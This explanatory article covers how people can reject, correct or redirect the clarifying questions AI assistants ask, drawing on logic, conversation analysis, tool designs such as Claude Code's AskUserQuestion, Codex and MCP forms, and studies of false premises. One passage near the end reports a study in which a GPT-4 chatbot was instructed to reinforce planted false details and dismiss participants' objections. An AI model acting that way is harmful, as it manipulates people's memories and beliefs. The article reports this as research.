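# Letting people reject, rephrase or redirect the questions AI systems ask them

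## What does a question take for granted, and how can an answerer push back?

People seldom tell an AI system everything a task requires, and many systems ask clarifying questions to fill the gaps. Before the person who has to answer (the answerer) reads a question, the system has chosen what to ask about and what to assume. In a closed question, it has also chosen a fixed set of answers. An open question gives the answerer more freedom because they answer in their own words, but the system still sets the topic and the assumptions. Together these choices make up the question's framing.

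Answerers can take back some control by pointing out that the question rests on a mistake, giving an answthat nobody listed, asking what the question means, or turning to something else. Linguists, logicians and survey researchers have studied such replies for decades, nearly always with human questioners. The concepts below come from that work, and it is still partly unclear how well they apply when an AI asks the questions.

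### Three things the asker fixes

Suppose a user tells a coding assistant to build an app with user accounts, and the assistant asks, "Should the app store passwords in Postgres or MongoDB?" Both are widely used database systems that could do the job, but this user wants people to log in through an outside provider, as they do with a "Sign in with Google" button. The provider checks who someone is and sends the result to the app, so the app won't store any passwords.

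The assistant's short question presupposes that the app will store passwords. A presupposition, or premise, is what must be true for any of the expected answers to be true. The assistant has also chosen which answers to list, two databases, and what the user should decide. It asks where to store passwords now, ahead of anything else the user might care about.

These can fail separately. A user who wants the app to store passwords, but in SQLite (a third database), accepts the premise and is willing to settle storage now, but the list of options is too short. Another user is content with Postgres but wants the assistant to fix a failing test before it works on accounts. The premise is true and the list is adequate, but this is the wrong question to answer now. In the original story the premise is false, and the other two fail as a result, because if the app has no passwords, there is no database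 to choose for them and nothing to settle about storing them.

### Direct answers and corrective answers

Logicians have a vocabulary for part of this, much of it from Belnap and Steel's *The logic of questions and answers* (1976). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Questions* reports their definitions. A direct answer "completely, but just completely, answers the question", though it need not be true. The password question has two direct answers, that the app should store passwords in Postgres and that it should store them in MongoDB. A question presupposes a statement if it can have no true direct answer unless the statement is true, and someone who denies such a statement gives a corrective answer. Belnap and Steel, like most theorists, do not count a corrective answer as a direct one. The encyclopedia's simplest example is "Was there a quorum at the meeting?", to which yes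 and no are direct answers and "The meeting did not take place" is a corrective one.

*Presuppositions of Questions and Commands*, a set of university course notes, says that a question inherits the presuppositions of its family of direct answers. So one can find what a question presupposes by writing out its direct answers and looking for what they all require. For example, both answers to the password question require that there be passwords for the app to store.

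The options a question lists can also carry a presupposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "Does Jones live in Italy, in Spain, or in Germany?", read as a choice among three, presupposes that Jones lives in one of those countries, so "none of them" is a corrective answer. By the same reasoning, the password question presupposes that one of the two databases is the right place, and the SQLite user corrects it just as much as the user with outside login does. The difference between the two corrections still matters when deciding which replies a system should accept, because a blank space for another database fixes a short list but can leave the assumption about passwords in place. "Premise" is therefore best kept for the assumption underneath the whole list.

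Logic helps less with the matter to be decided. For the user with the failing test, "Postgres" is a true and direct answer, and the definitions don't account for the wrong timing. The encyclopedia does include one helpful example. Someone asked "If Ann is coming, will Bill come as well?" may reply that Ann is not coming, which dispels the issue without resolving it as the asker intended. The outside-login user's correction works the same way, since the assistant no longer needs a database for passwords, although nobody has chosen one.

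### What happens when nobody objects

A false premise in a question can do harm because the conversation usually carries on despite it. The philosopher David Lewis explained why in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979). If somebody says something that requires a presupposition not yet in place, the presupposition comes into existence at that moment, provided that nobody objects. He called this accommodation. For example, someone who remarks out of the blue that all Fred's children are asleep makes it common ground that Fred has children. An objection stops the process, as when someone answers a remark about the king of France with "But France has three kings!"

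Lewis contrasted this with baseball. A batter who walks to first base after three balls instead of the required four has played incorrectly, and his walking does not turn three balls into four. In conversation, though, the score tends to shift so that whatever somebody has just said counts as correct play. Lewis said this tendency holds other things being equal and within certain limits, and he admitted that he had not yet stated the rule very well.

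If the user in the example picks Postgres, perhaps because it is the database they know, they have answered a question about passwords without objecting to anything. The assistant goes on to create a table with a password column, then a page for resetting forgotten passwords, and each step looks reasonable given the one before.

On Lewis's rule, the premise enters the conversation with the question, so it is easiest to object in the very next reply. An objection three steps later means withdrawing an answer and probably throwing away code. Accommodation is also weaker than belief, since the parties may, as Lewis allowed, only purport to take the presupposition for granted. From the single word "Postgres", the assistant cannot tell whether the user wants passwords, failed to notice the assumption, or noticed it and let it pass. Experimenters have measured how often people miss a false premise.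 Lewis argued from invented examples of human talk, and whether an AI system treats an unchallenged premise the same way depends on the system. Still, if an assistant plans its next step from the transcript, nothing there suggests that the passwords are in doubt.

### Replies that fit the question and replies that change it

Conversation analysts, who study recordings of talk turn by turn, look at the form of a reply as well as its content. *Grammar and social organization* (Raymond, 2003) describes a preference in English for "type-conforming" responses to yes–no questions, meaning responses that contain a yes or a no. In this field, a "preference" is the pattern speakers treat as normal, regardless of what they privately want. An answerer who gives a type-conforming response also accepts the question's terms and presuppositions.

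The password question has a different form, which *Alternative questions and their responses in English interaction* covers directly. The study examines 40 "X or Y" questions from American English phone calls and face-to-face conversations. A conforming reply to such a question repeats at least part of one of the options, so "Postgres" and "MongoDB" would conform but "SQLite" would not. Speakers confirmed the first or second option without any sign of trouble, and some sidestepped the choice by supplying a third. Such questions are uncommon between people, making up under 3 per cent of all questions in an earlier count that the study cites. The recordings contained 75 of them, but the study set aside 35 that served to clear up a problem with earlier talk. A coding assistant's clarifying question is fairly similar to those 35.

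A conforming answer can be true and still mislead. *Transformative answers* (Stivers and Hayashi, 2010) describes a man called Roy, who rents a house near the beach. A visitor asks him whether he has seen Dennis Rodman, the basketball player, and Roy replies, "He sold his place." A plain "no" would have been accurate, but it would have implied that Roy had had chances to see Rodman and missed them. The same problem can arise when an assistant asks a user, "Are the passwords going into Postgres?" If no passwords will be stored, "no" is true but could lead the assistant to look for somewhere else to put them.

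Roy's reply is what Stivers and Hayashi call a transformative answer, in which the answerer alters the question after it is asked by confirming or denying a somewhat different one. They found such answers in 12 per cent of 204 English answers and 7 per cent of 182 Japanese ones, all from everyday conversation. Of the English answers, 82 per cent conformed to the question, and the remaining 6 per cent were direct but did not conform, for instance because the answerer repeated the proposition instead of saying yes. These figures measure how often people resist questions in ordinary talk, mostly with people they know, but not how many of the questions deserved resistance.

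Stivers and Hayashi closely analysed 69 transformative answers to yes–no questions and sorted them by what the answerer changed. In 24, the answerer changed the terms of the question. When asked whether he has ever eaten steak tartare, a man says that he tried it once, which replaces "eaten" with something weaker and confirms that instead. In the other 45, the answerer changed the agenda, meaning what the questioner was trying to do by asking. When asked whether she is excited to meet a childhood friend again, a student says she just hopes that it will be normal, which replaces a question about her feelings with one about her hopes. When asked whether Reno is close to San Jose, a man says that it takes about five hours by car and lets the asker decide whether that is close. Challenges to a presupposition, like Roy's, also belong with the agenda cases. Stivers and Hayashi regard them as an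 especially strong form of resistance, because the answerer treats the question as invalid and does not try to answer it.

The user with outside login can respond in either way. By answering "Just the provider's login tokens, in Postgres", the user changes a term, replacing passwords with tokens (the data a provider uses to vouch for someone), and then answers the storage question as asked. By answering "People will log in with Google", the user changes the agenda and doesn't address databases.

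Both replies depend on the asker to draw the conclusion. Stivers and Hayashi note that speakers rarely say openly that they are adjusting the question, and that the adjustment succeeds only if the questioner accepts it. The man who asked about Reno did not quite accept it. He took five hours to mean that it was close, and the other man eventually told him outright that it was not. An assistant could make a similar mistake with "People will log in with Google" by treating Google login as an extra feature and keeping the password table, so a user who wants to be safe has to make the correction explicit.

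### Why pushing back takes more effort

Answering a question as asked takes little effort because the asker has already supplied the words. Someone who objects has to find the faulty assumption, put it into words and often supply the correct fact. Speech adds time pressure. According to work cited in *Alternative questions and their responses in English interaction*, the gap between two speakers' turns lasts on average about a third of the time a speaker needs to plan and produce a turn, so people prepare their reply before the question has ended. Answers that accept or confirm also come faster than others. A user typing to a coding assistant doesn't face this time pressure, but writing a sentence is still more work than picking an option.

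Resisting a question can also affect the relationship between the two parties. Stivers and Hayashi distinguish alignment, which is going along with a question's terms and presuppositions, from affiliation, which is going along with what the questioner is trying to accomplish. An answerer who changes only the terms gives up some alignment, while one who changes the agenda gives up both. Clayman's *Answers and evasions* (2001) found that broadcast interviewees work to soften their resistance. Those who resist openly engage in "damage control", and those who resist covertly take steps to make the resistance less conspicuous. Interviewees have an audience and a journalist who may press them, so they probably face more serious social consequences than most answerers. These consequences are plausibly smaller with a coding assistant, though none of these studies had a machine asking the questions.

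To reject a premise, a person also has to be fairly sure that it is false, which may well be harder when an AI asks the question. A user who only half understands login through an outside service may reasonably take the assistant's question as evidence that the app needs a password store after all, because the assistant seems knowledgeable about these things.

Pushing back on a question can still be cooperative. Stivers and Hayashi found agenda changes to be the least cooperative of the answers they studied, but they measured cooperation against the question. The user and assistant also share a larger aim, a working app, and the corrective reply helps with that far more than "Postgres" does. *Evasion In Question-Answer Argumentation* (1998) makes the general point that a fitting answer to a loaded question may have to be something other than simple and direct.

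### Five moves and what each can reach

For practical purposes, an answerer can push back in five ways. They differ in which of the three fixed things they can change.

| Move | Example reply | Premise (the app stores passwords) | Listed answers (two databases) | Matter to be decided (password storage, now) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the premise | "The app won't store passwords." | Changes it | Fall with the premise | Removes it, names no successor |
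| Give an unlisted answer | "SQLite." | Confirms it | Extends them | Leaves it |
| Ask for a rewording | "Which passwords do you mean?" | Changes only if the asker revises it | Change only if the asker revises them | Changes only if the asker revises it |
| Offer a rewording | "Ask me how people should log in." | Can drop it | Can replace them | Can replace it |
| Redirect | "Fix the failing test first." | Leaves it | Leaves them | Replaces it |
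| Decline | "I'd rather skip this one." | Leaves it | Leaves them | Postpones it or leaves it to the asker |

Rewording has two rows in the table because asking for a new wording and offering one work differently. A user who asks which passwords the assistant means hasn't changed the question yet, but has put off accepting its premise. This suits someone who senses that the question is off without knowing why. Between people, however, Stivers and Hayashi observe that querying a question halts the exchange and implies that the asker should rephrase it, which can amount to strong resistance. A user who offers a rewording takes over the asker's role and can change all three things, but only if they already know a better question.

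Giving an answer that isn't listed can make matters worse when the problem is the question's premise. A user who names a third database slightly reinforces the assumption that there are passwords to store. Even "with the login provider" is ambiguous, because the assistant might think the provider is another place where the app stores its passwords.

Redirecting a question can also leave its premise unchallenged, even though it looks like the boldest move. In one of the recorded conversations, Nancy has mentioned that she forwards her former partner's mail, and a friend asks whether she knows where he is. Nancy replies that none of the mail has ever come back. She returns the talk to the mail but never disputes the friend's assumption that whoever has a man's address knows where he is. Similarly, the user who tells the assistant to fix the failing test changes the subject without disputing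 the premise of the assistant's question. Under Lewis's rule, an unchallenged premise stands, so the assistant may return to the password table as soon as the test passes.

Declining to answer is the weakest way to push back, because "I don't know" and "you choose" give the assistant no reason to doubt the question's premise. "You choose" also leaves the assistant to pick between the same two databases. The assistant can't tell from either reply whether the user has no opinion, doesn't know enough to answer or thinks the question makes no sense.

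In free text, a user can combine several moves. "The app won't store passwords, people log in through a provider, so set that up next" rejects the question's premise, corrects the assistant's understanding, and redirects it to another task. Not all software gives users a place to type such a reply, and interfaces differ a good deal in which of the five moves they allow.

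## How can people decline, correct or redirect the questions AI systems ask today?

A user in an ordinary chat with an AI system can make all five moves, because the reply box accepts any text. Many coding assistants now also ask questions by calling a tool that displays a short menu or form, and the software sends the user's selection back to the model. Which moves the user can make then depends on what the menu's designers allowed.

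Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) explains the reasons behind one such tool, AskUserQuestion, in the company's coding assistant Claude Code. Claude could already ask questions in plain text, but its developers felt that answering them took too long. They first attached questions to the tool Claude uses to present a plan, which confused Claude because it had to deliver a plan and ask about it at the same time. They then told Claude to write its questions in a fixed text format, but it sometimes dropped options or added sentences. They settled on a separate tool that opens a window and halts the agent until the user answers. GitHub (2026) has added a similar tool to its Copilot CLI assistant, and Google's *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* describes another.

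Some users want these menus too. In *Let a Codex skill raise a modal*, a June 2026 post on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that people scroll past a question in chat and answer it with "a vague half-sentence". A menu gets a quick, definite reply, but it can leave users no place to object.

### Claude Code's multiple-choice questions

In each call to AskUserQuestion, Claude writes one to four questions and two to four options for each. Developers can build their own applications around the same agent with Anthropic's software development kit (SDK). According to Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, such an application has to display Claude's questions and return the user's selections, and it can't add its own questions.

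The SDK doesn't display an "Other" option, so Anthropic tells developers who want free text to add one after Claude's options and to send back what the user typed instead of the word "Other". Its sample terminal program has no "Other" option but accepts either an option's number or any typed text, such as "jquery" or "i don't know". If a developer does neither, the user can only pick from Claude's list.

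People can use a free-text field to decline, correct or redirect a question, as well as to give an unlisted answer. But the application still returns whatever they type as an answer, paired with the wording of the question. If the question were about passwords, "SQLite" and "People will log in with Google" would both be recorded as answers to it. Claude may well understand the second as a correction, but it has to work that out from the words alone.

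Anthropic also provides a separate "response" field for applications that let the user dismiss the questions and type a general reply. Claude then receives "The user responded:" followed by the text, in place of the list of answers. This works better for rejecting a premise or redirecting Claude, because the user doesn't have to fit the reply to a particular question. It is especially useful when several questions share a false premise. For example, if Claude wrongly assumes that an application will use passwords and asks which database should hold them, how long they must be and how users should reset them, one general reply can reject all three questions. With "Other", the user would have to object three times or hope that Claude applies one objection to the rest. However, the general reply replaces the whole list, so if a fourth question was sound, the user has to answer it in the same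 text.

Anthropic's documentation has less on what happens when the user declines without giving a reason. In an unsigned tutorial, *Ask User Question.mp4*, Claude reports that "the user declined to answer questions", which would leave the model without the user's reason. Unanswered questions have also been a problem. Anthropic's release notes from July 2026 list a change that stops AskUserQuestion windows from continuing on their own by default, though users can still turn on an idle timeout. If they do, the agent can move on from a question whose premise nobody has accepted or even read.

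### Permission requests

Claude also asks for permission before it takes certain actions, such as running a command or deleting a file. An application can answer these requests in more ways than a multiple-choice question. Anthropic lists approving the action, approving it with changes, approving it and remembering the choice, rejecting it with a reason, suggesting an alternative, and redirecting Claude entirely.

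Suppose nobody objected to the password question, and Claude now asks to run a command that creates a table with a password column. The user could reject the command and explain that the app won't store passwords. They could suggest a table for login tokens instead, which also blocks the command. Or they could bypass the request by sending a new instruction to fix the failing test. The false premise is probably easier to notice here than in the original question, because the command explicitly includes a password column. But the user sees the command only after Claude has planned around the mistake.

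Approving with changes lets the user, or the application on the user's behalf, edit a command before it runs. According to Anthropic's documentation from May 2026, Claude "sees the result but isn't told you changed anything". If the user deletes the password column this way, the database comes out right, but the edit does little to correct the premise behind the command, and Claude might go on to write a login page that looks for the missing column.

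These replies also depend on the developer. The same documentation includes a minimal program that asks for "y" or "n" and treats anything except "y" as a refusal, sending Claude the fixed message "User denied this action". If someone rejects a question's premise by typing "no, people log in with Google", the program discards the explanation.

Users of OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, decline a proposed action in one step and explain why in another. In OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, they can accept a proposed file change, accept such changes for the whole session, decline or cancel. For commands, they can also approve a change to the rules on what may run. None of these decisions includes a field for a reason, but users can make a correction separately by adding a message to the work in progress or interrupting it.

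### Forms that return "accept", "decline" or "cancel"

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that connects AI applications to outside programs, called servers, which supply tools and data. A server can use a feature called elicitation to ask the user a question through the AI application. The user sees the question while working with an AI, but it may come from ordinary software, with wording that a programmer wrote in advance.

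The Model Context Protocol specification limits an elicitation form to a flat list of fields. Each field takes text, a number, a yes or no, or a choice from a list, and no field can contain other fields. The designers left out complex structures to keep things simple for the applications that display the forms. A server therefore can't nest the database question under a "yes" to "Will the app store passwords?" It has to ask both questions on the same form or send a second form.

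The user's reply comes back with one of three actions: "accept" if they submitted the form, "decline" if they explicitly refused, or "cancel" if they dismissed it without choosing, for example by pressing Escape. "Cancel" also covers a browser that failed to load. Normally, only "accept" replies include content.

A user who declines because their app has no passwords sends an MCP server the same message as one who considers the matter private, so the server can't tell a false premise from a refusal. The specification suggests that a server might respond to a decline by offering alternatives, which in the password example could mean a longer list of databases. Human interviewers, and the AI interviewers now used on the telephone, can follow up a "don't know" with another question. An MCP server can also send another form, but the decline doesn't indicate what that form should ask.

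The Agent Client Protocol (ACP) connects AI agents to the programs in which people use them, such as code editors. According to the proposal to add forms to ACP, agents previously had to rely on settings fixed in advance or on questions written into their ordinary text. The forms copy MCP's three actions but are stricter about refusals. In MCP, content is only "typically omitted" from a decline, so a server and an application could in principle agree to include a reason. Under ACP, the receiver must ignore any content that accompanies a decline or cancellation. An agent must also treat any action it doesn't recognise as "cancel". If the maker of an editor added a "this question makes no sense" button with its own action, an agent that follows the standard would respond as if the user had closed the window.

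ACP does make the reply more reliable in two ways. An application that can't display a form should return an error instead of "decline" or "cancel", because those are supposed to report a user's choice. An invalid value also affects only its own field, so if a user typed "SQLite" where the form expected one of two other databases, the rest of the reply could still be used.

Both protocols already allow forms to include an optional text field such as "Is anything wrong with this question?" The user could then leave the database field blank, explain about Google login in the text field and submit the form. This works only if the database field is also optional and the form's author thought to add the text field.

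### Who decides whether there is an "Other"?

LangChain, a company that makes open-source software for building AI agents, has an ask_user tool that lets a model ask for free text, one choice from a list or several. LangChain tells the model in the tool's description that both kinds of list always include an "Other" option where the user can type an answer. Users must answer each question unless the model marks it optional, so someone who wants to skip a required question has to write something. This is a nuisance for people with no opinion, but it makes objections more likely to come with a reason.

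In Codex, the model has had more control over whether users can write their own answers. Rao, in *Feat: request user input tool*, introduced a tool that asks one to three questions per call and told the model to prefer one. In January 2026, OpenAI's developers added a setting called isOther in *Feat: add isOther to question returned by request user input tool*. The model must set it to true or false for each question, and "true" adds a free-form choice to the two or three options the model has written. The model therefore chooses the premise, the options and whether the user can answer outside them. If it assumes that passwords go in one of two databases, it may not add a free-form choice, even though the user needs one most in that case. The open-source coding client *codewhale-tui 0.8.62* has a similar setting that is off unless the model turns it on.

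In *Refine request_user_input TUI interactions and option UX*, Cunningham then had Codex display the free-form choice as "None of the above", with a hint that the user may add details in a note. The note is optional, and a user who leaves it blank rejects the list without explaining whether it lacks the right database or they object to storing passwords at all. The LangChain tool avoids this ambiguity when the user fills in "Other", because the typed text is the answer.

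Later test builds of Codex changed the arrangement again, according to *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (2026), a third-party blog post from early September. The list of choices ends in a text field labelled "Other", which can't be submitted blank. The agent no longer stops work when it asks a question. Questions wait behind an on-screen counter until the user opens them, and if the user skips one, the agent gets no reply. This is convenient during a long job, but by the time the user explains that there are no passwords, the agent may already have written code that assumes there are.

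The table below shows how each design handles the five moves. "Typed" means the user can make the move in free text, and the model has to recognise it.

| Design | Give an unlisted answer | Reject the premise | Ask for or offer a rewording | Redirect | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AskUserQuestion, Claude's options only | No | No | No | By a separate message, if the app allows one | Depends on the app |
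| AskUserQuestion with "Other" | Typed | Typed, returned as an answer | Typed, returned as an answer | Typed, returned as an answer | Typed |
| AskUserQuestion with a general reply | Typed | Typed, separate from the question | Typed, separate from the question | Typed, separate from the question | Typed |
| Claude permission request | Edit the action or suggest another | Reject with a reason | Reject with a message | New instruction | Reject |
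| MCP or ACP form | Only in a text field | Only in a text field | Only in a text field | Outside the form | Yes, normally without a reason |
| LangChain's ask_user | Typed | Typed | Typed | Typed | Skip only if optional |
| Codex (January 2026) with isOther on | "None of the above" and a note | Same | Same | Same, or a separate message | Leave unanswered |

An opt-out option can't help with questions that the model never asks. LangChain tells models not to use ask_user for simple yes/no confirmations and to proceed on their best judgment. That is sensible for trivial matters, but a model could easily mistake a yes/no question like "Will the app store passwords?" for a simple confirmation and go straight to the choice of database. Similarly, *Plan prompt*, a set of instructions for Codex's planning mode, tells the model not to ask when it has found a single best match for what it was looking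 for, and to record the match as an assumption in the final plan. The user can still object at that point if they read the plan closely.

AI systems can also reword a question before users see it. For *Structured Input Showdown*, one developer informally tested several assistants by giving them exact text for their questions and options, and the models rewrote it. Claude Code abbreviated long descriptions, and Codex often reduced a question to keywords. A designer who adds "or tell me if this doesn't apply" to a question therefore can't be sure that users will see it.

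### Recommended options and pre-filled answers

In January 2026, Codex's instructions told the model to put the option it recommends first and add "(Recommended)" to its label, so users see which answer the model recommends before they choose. This is partly useful, because the model may have read the whole codebase and found that the project already uses Postgres, and a user who knows little about databases may welcome the advice.

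A recommendation such as "Postgres (Recommended)" tells the user which of two databases to choose, which is useful only if the app has data to store in one. The label may further convince a user who already takes the question as evidence that the app needs to store passwords, even though the assistant has only compared the two databases.

A default goes further, because it supplies an answer before the user does anything. Both MCP and ACP let the asker attach a default value to a field, and they advise applications that support defaults to fill it in on the form. Users must be able to review and change their responses before sending them. But if a user submits the form untouched, the default comes back under "accept", just as it would if they had weighed both databases and chosen that one. As with the single word "Postgres" in conversation, the asker can't tell whether the user agreed or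 wasn't paying attention.

Defaults can also make it easier to opt out. When a Codex user submits a set of questions with some unanswered, Cunningham's design asks for confirmation with "Proceed" preselected, so the user can leave questions blank by accepting the default. Baumann's change to Codex's planning instructions favours approval instead. Before writing a full plan, the model shows a short summary with one listed option, "Approve", and the user must choose "None of the above" to ask for edits. A user who wants to change only one point therefore has to choose a label that sounds like a rejection of the whole summary.

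### The password question in two designs

Suppose first that Codex asks the question with isOther on, in the January 2026 design. The user sees the numbered options "Postgres (Recommended)", "MongoDB" and "None of the above". Pressing 1 immediately submits Postgres. To correct the premise, the user has to move to "None of the above", press Tab to open a note, type that the app won't store passwords because people will log in with Google, and submit. Without the note, Codex receives only a rejection of both databases, and it could reasonably suggest SQLite next.

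With isOther off, the user has worse choices. They can leave the question unanswered, which doesn't explain why, or pick Postgres and attach a note that contradicts that answer. They can also send a separate message if they realise that none of the options fits.

Now suppose an MCP server for setting up databases sends the question as a form. (MCP forbids forms that ask for passwords, but a form can ask where to store them.) The form has one required field, a list of the two databases with Postgres preselected. Submitting it returns "accept" and "Postgres", and the server starts setting up the password table. The user can instead decline, which sends the server a refusal. The server might then offer a third database or stop.

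The user could also explain the mistake to the AI application in the ordinary chat. The form doesn't send this explanation to the server, so the application's model would have to understand it and either send the server a different request or stop using the server for this task. This may work well with a capable model, but it relies on the chat rather than the form, and a user who sees only the form may not think of it.

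### How often do people use these options?

These documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, LangChain and the two protocols contain no figures for how often users choose "Other", dismiss a question or decline it. Anthropic reports that Claude seemed to like calling AskUserQuestion and that its outputs worked well, though this describes Claude's use of the tool more than users' responses.

Companies could probably count declines and skipped questions easily, because the software records them as separate events. Somebody would have to read the text typed under "Other" to separate users who wanted another database from users who rejected the premise. Even then, a low count could mean either that the questions were good or that people didn't notice a false premise and pressed 1.

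## Do people reject a false premise when they are allowed to?

Psychologists can measure how often people miss a false premise by planting one in a question. In the best-known example, they ask how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, and the usual answer is "two". People often make this mistake even though they know that Noah took the animals in the Bible story. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion.

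In the first study of the Moses illusion, from 1981, Erickson and Mattson told participants that some questions might be unanswerable. People still answered 52 per cent of the faulty questions as though nothing was wrong, though they knew enough to spot the mistake, according to *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020). Participants in such experiments usually wrote or spoke their answers, but Speckmann and Unkelbach let people object by picking an option, as a user might in a coding assistant's menu.

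### When "can't be answered" is always an option

Their four experiments had 914 participants. Each participant answered 40 multiple-choice trivia questions, half of which contained a planted mistake. One asked which country Margaret Thatcher was president of, and another who found the glass slipper lost by Snow White. The four options were always the answer to the sound version of the question ("two" for the Ark), a wrong answer ("three"), an option for rejecting the question, and "don't know". The rejection option read "can't say" in two experiments and "This question can't be answered in this form" in the other two. The instructions explained that some questions had no answer and told participants which option to pick for those questions.

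In the first experiment, 98 students rejected 39 per cent of the faulty questions and answered 49 per cent as though they were sound. In the second, 200 Americans who took part online rejected 32 per cent. They also answered an open question about each fact, such as which biblical figure took the animals onto the Ark, and got 73 per cent right. Leaving out questions about facts they didn't know reduced the rate of mistaken answers only from 54 to 52 per cent, so ignorance explains very little of the illusion.

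The other two experiments tested whether students would catch more mistakes for money. Some students gained 15 or 30 cents for each correct answer and lost the same amount for each wrong one, while "don't know" cost nothing. The table combines the results of both experiments.

| Gain or loss per answer | Rejected a faulty question | Answered it as though sound | Said "don't know" to it | Rejected a sound question |
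|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 45% | 9% | 11% |
| 15 cents | 45% | 41% | 11% | 11% |
| 30 cents | 46% | 39% | 12% | 11% |

Even the higher payment raised the rejection rate by only two percentage points, and the total number of correct answers did not change significantly. Participants who could lose money gave fewer mistaken answers mainly because they said "don't know" more often. Speckmann and Unkelbach estimate that they paid about €4 per person to prevent one mistaken answer.

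The students also rejected 11 per cent of the sound questions, which affects how far an assistant should trust a rejection. Half of the questions in these experiments were faulty, so about 80 per cent of the unpaid students' rejections were right. If only one question in twenty had been faulty, then at the same rates about 17 per cent of their rejections would have been right. The online Americans, who had a somewhat different set of questions, rejected about 2 per cent of the sound ones, and people may well make fewer such errors about their own projects than about trivia. Still, an assistant that receives a rejection without a reason should probably ask what was wrong before it abandons the premise.

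### Why people miss the mistake

Politeness is one possible explanation. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people expect conversation to be cooperative, and someone who expects this will also expect a question to have an answer. They might notice "Moses", assume the asker meant Noah, and reply "two". In Lewis's terms, they would be going along with the presupposition without believing it.

Speckmann and Unkelbach's results make this unlikely as the main cause. Their instructions asked people to reject faulty questions, and the option to do so was always on the screen. In the last two experiments, answering "two" out of politeness could also cost participants up to 30 cents. Speckmann and Unkelbach also describe an earlier experiment by Reder and Kusbit, who told some participants to overlook small mistakes and answer "two", and others to reply "can't say". Judging by their errors and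 response times, participants found it easier to overlook mistakes than to report them, although overlooking a mistake should take an extra step if people notice it and then decide to ignore it.

Politeness may still play a small part. Other researchers weakened the illusion by making questions harder to process, or by exposing people to a fishy smell, which English speakers associate with suspicion. Suspicious people may be less willing to let a mistake pass, or they may read more closely. Speckmann and Unkelbach acknowledge that people tend to avoid "none of the above" in multiple-choice questions, which could have slightly lowered the rejection rates in their study. The same tendency may be a problem for Codex's January 2026 menus, where "None of the above" was the only listed option for every kind of objection.

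Speckmann and Unkelbach think their results best fit Reder and Cleeremans's partial-matching hypothesis, which says that people compare only some parts of a question with what they remember and answer once enough matches. The animals, the Ark and the number of each kind match the story of Noah, and Moses is close enough to Noah not to stand out. When Erickson and Mattson replaced Moses with Nixon, the illusion disappeared. Reder and Cleeremans thought people match partially to save effort. Speckmann and Unkelbach doubt this, because money should have persuaded students to make the effort.

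If partial matching is right, the password question is probably more like the Moses question than the Nixon one, because passwords fit in with users, accounts, storage and databases. A question about where to store the users' fingerprints would be much easier to catch. An AI system's false premises are probably plausible in most cases, because the system bases its guesses on what similar projects need, and people tend to miss plausible mistakes.

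In *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) tested whether more thought helps people reject faulty questions. They gave 100 Americans 20 questions adapted from Speckmann and Unkelbach's set, half of them faulty. Participants first had five seconds to answer each question while remembering a pattern of crosses on a grid, which left them little capacity for reflection. They then saw the question again with no time limit. They rejected 20 per cent of the faulty questions at first and 36 per cent after reflection. In a second experiment, with a four-second limit and a harder pattern to remember, the rates were 13 and 34 per cent.

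Extra time helped, but people still failed to reject nearly two thirds of the faulty questions. Reflection wasn't always necessary. In the first experiment, when participants correctly rejected a question in their final answer, they had already rejected it in their quick answer about half the time.

Participants who missed a mistake often had some doubt. In the first experiment, they rated their confidence in these quick, incorrect answers at 72 out of 100 on average, compared with 90 for correct answers to sound questions. A menu that records only "Postgres" doesn't record this doubt. An assistant could ask how sure the user is and check its premise again when confidence is low. But Beucler and colleagues found that people had less doubt about the questions that fooled the most participants, so this check would work worst for the false premises that are hardest to spot.

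### An AI interviewer with false premises

The trivia questions in these studies had no consequences outside the experiment, and participants read them on a page. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment in which an AI system asked people questions with false premises. The experiment measured what people later remembered, not whether they objected.

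The researchers showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery and divided them into four equal groups. Three groups answered 25 yes–no questions about the video, five of which contained a false detail. One was whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car". The robbers had arrived on foot, so anyone who answered yes or no accepted the false detail that there was a car.

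One group answered these questions in an online survey. Another typed answers to a scripted chatbot that moved on to the next question after each reply. A third group had a chatbot that also used the language model GPT-4 to comment on their answers. The control group had no interview. Afterwards, everyone rated on a seven-point scale whether they had seen each of the five false details, such as the robbers arriving by car. The researchers counted any rating on the "yes" side as a false memory. Nearly all participants answered the same questions again a week later. The table gives the average share of the five details that people falsely remembered.

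| Group | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

On the same day, the generative chatbot's group had significantly more false memories than each of the other groups. The scripted chatbot and survey groups did not differ significantly, so the chat format alone seems to matter less than what the chatbot said about people's answers. A week later, the generative chatbot's group still had significantly more false memories than the control group, but not significantly more than the scripted chatbot or survey groups. False memories had nearly doubled in the control group by then, perhaps because the first set of follow-up questions had mentioned a car and a tattoo. The generative chatbot's group was also more confident in its false memories than the control group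 both times.

Chan and colleagues designed the generative chatbot to be a particularly bad interviewer. They told GPT-4 to confirm an answer that matched either the facts or the planted detail, and to describe other answers as out of line with the evidence. When one participant said that there had been a camera where the robbers left their car, the chatbot praised the answer and added that the camera had probably filmed the car. The results therefore show how much harm a chatbot can do by reinforcing a false premise, but not how often an ordinary assistant would do this. GPT-4 is also an older model, from 2023.

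The experiment also doesn't test whether letting people reject a premise would help. The survey allowed only yes or no answers. Both chatbots accepted any text, so people could object, but the generative one was instructed to argue with them. When it asked about "the robber with the tattoo", one participant replied, "I'm not sure there was a robber with a tattoo." The chatbot said that this did not match its records and suggested that the tattoo had been easy to miss. The participant later reported having seen a tattoo, so the chatbot's reply apparently undid the objection, though one case can't show how often this happens. A fair test would add a chatbot that accepts corrections and drops the false detail. Chan and colleagues propose studying explicit warnings and interfaces that encourage critical thinking.

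### Teaching witnesses to correct the interviewer

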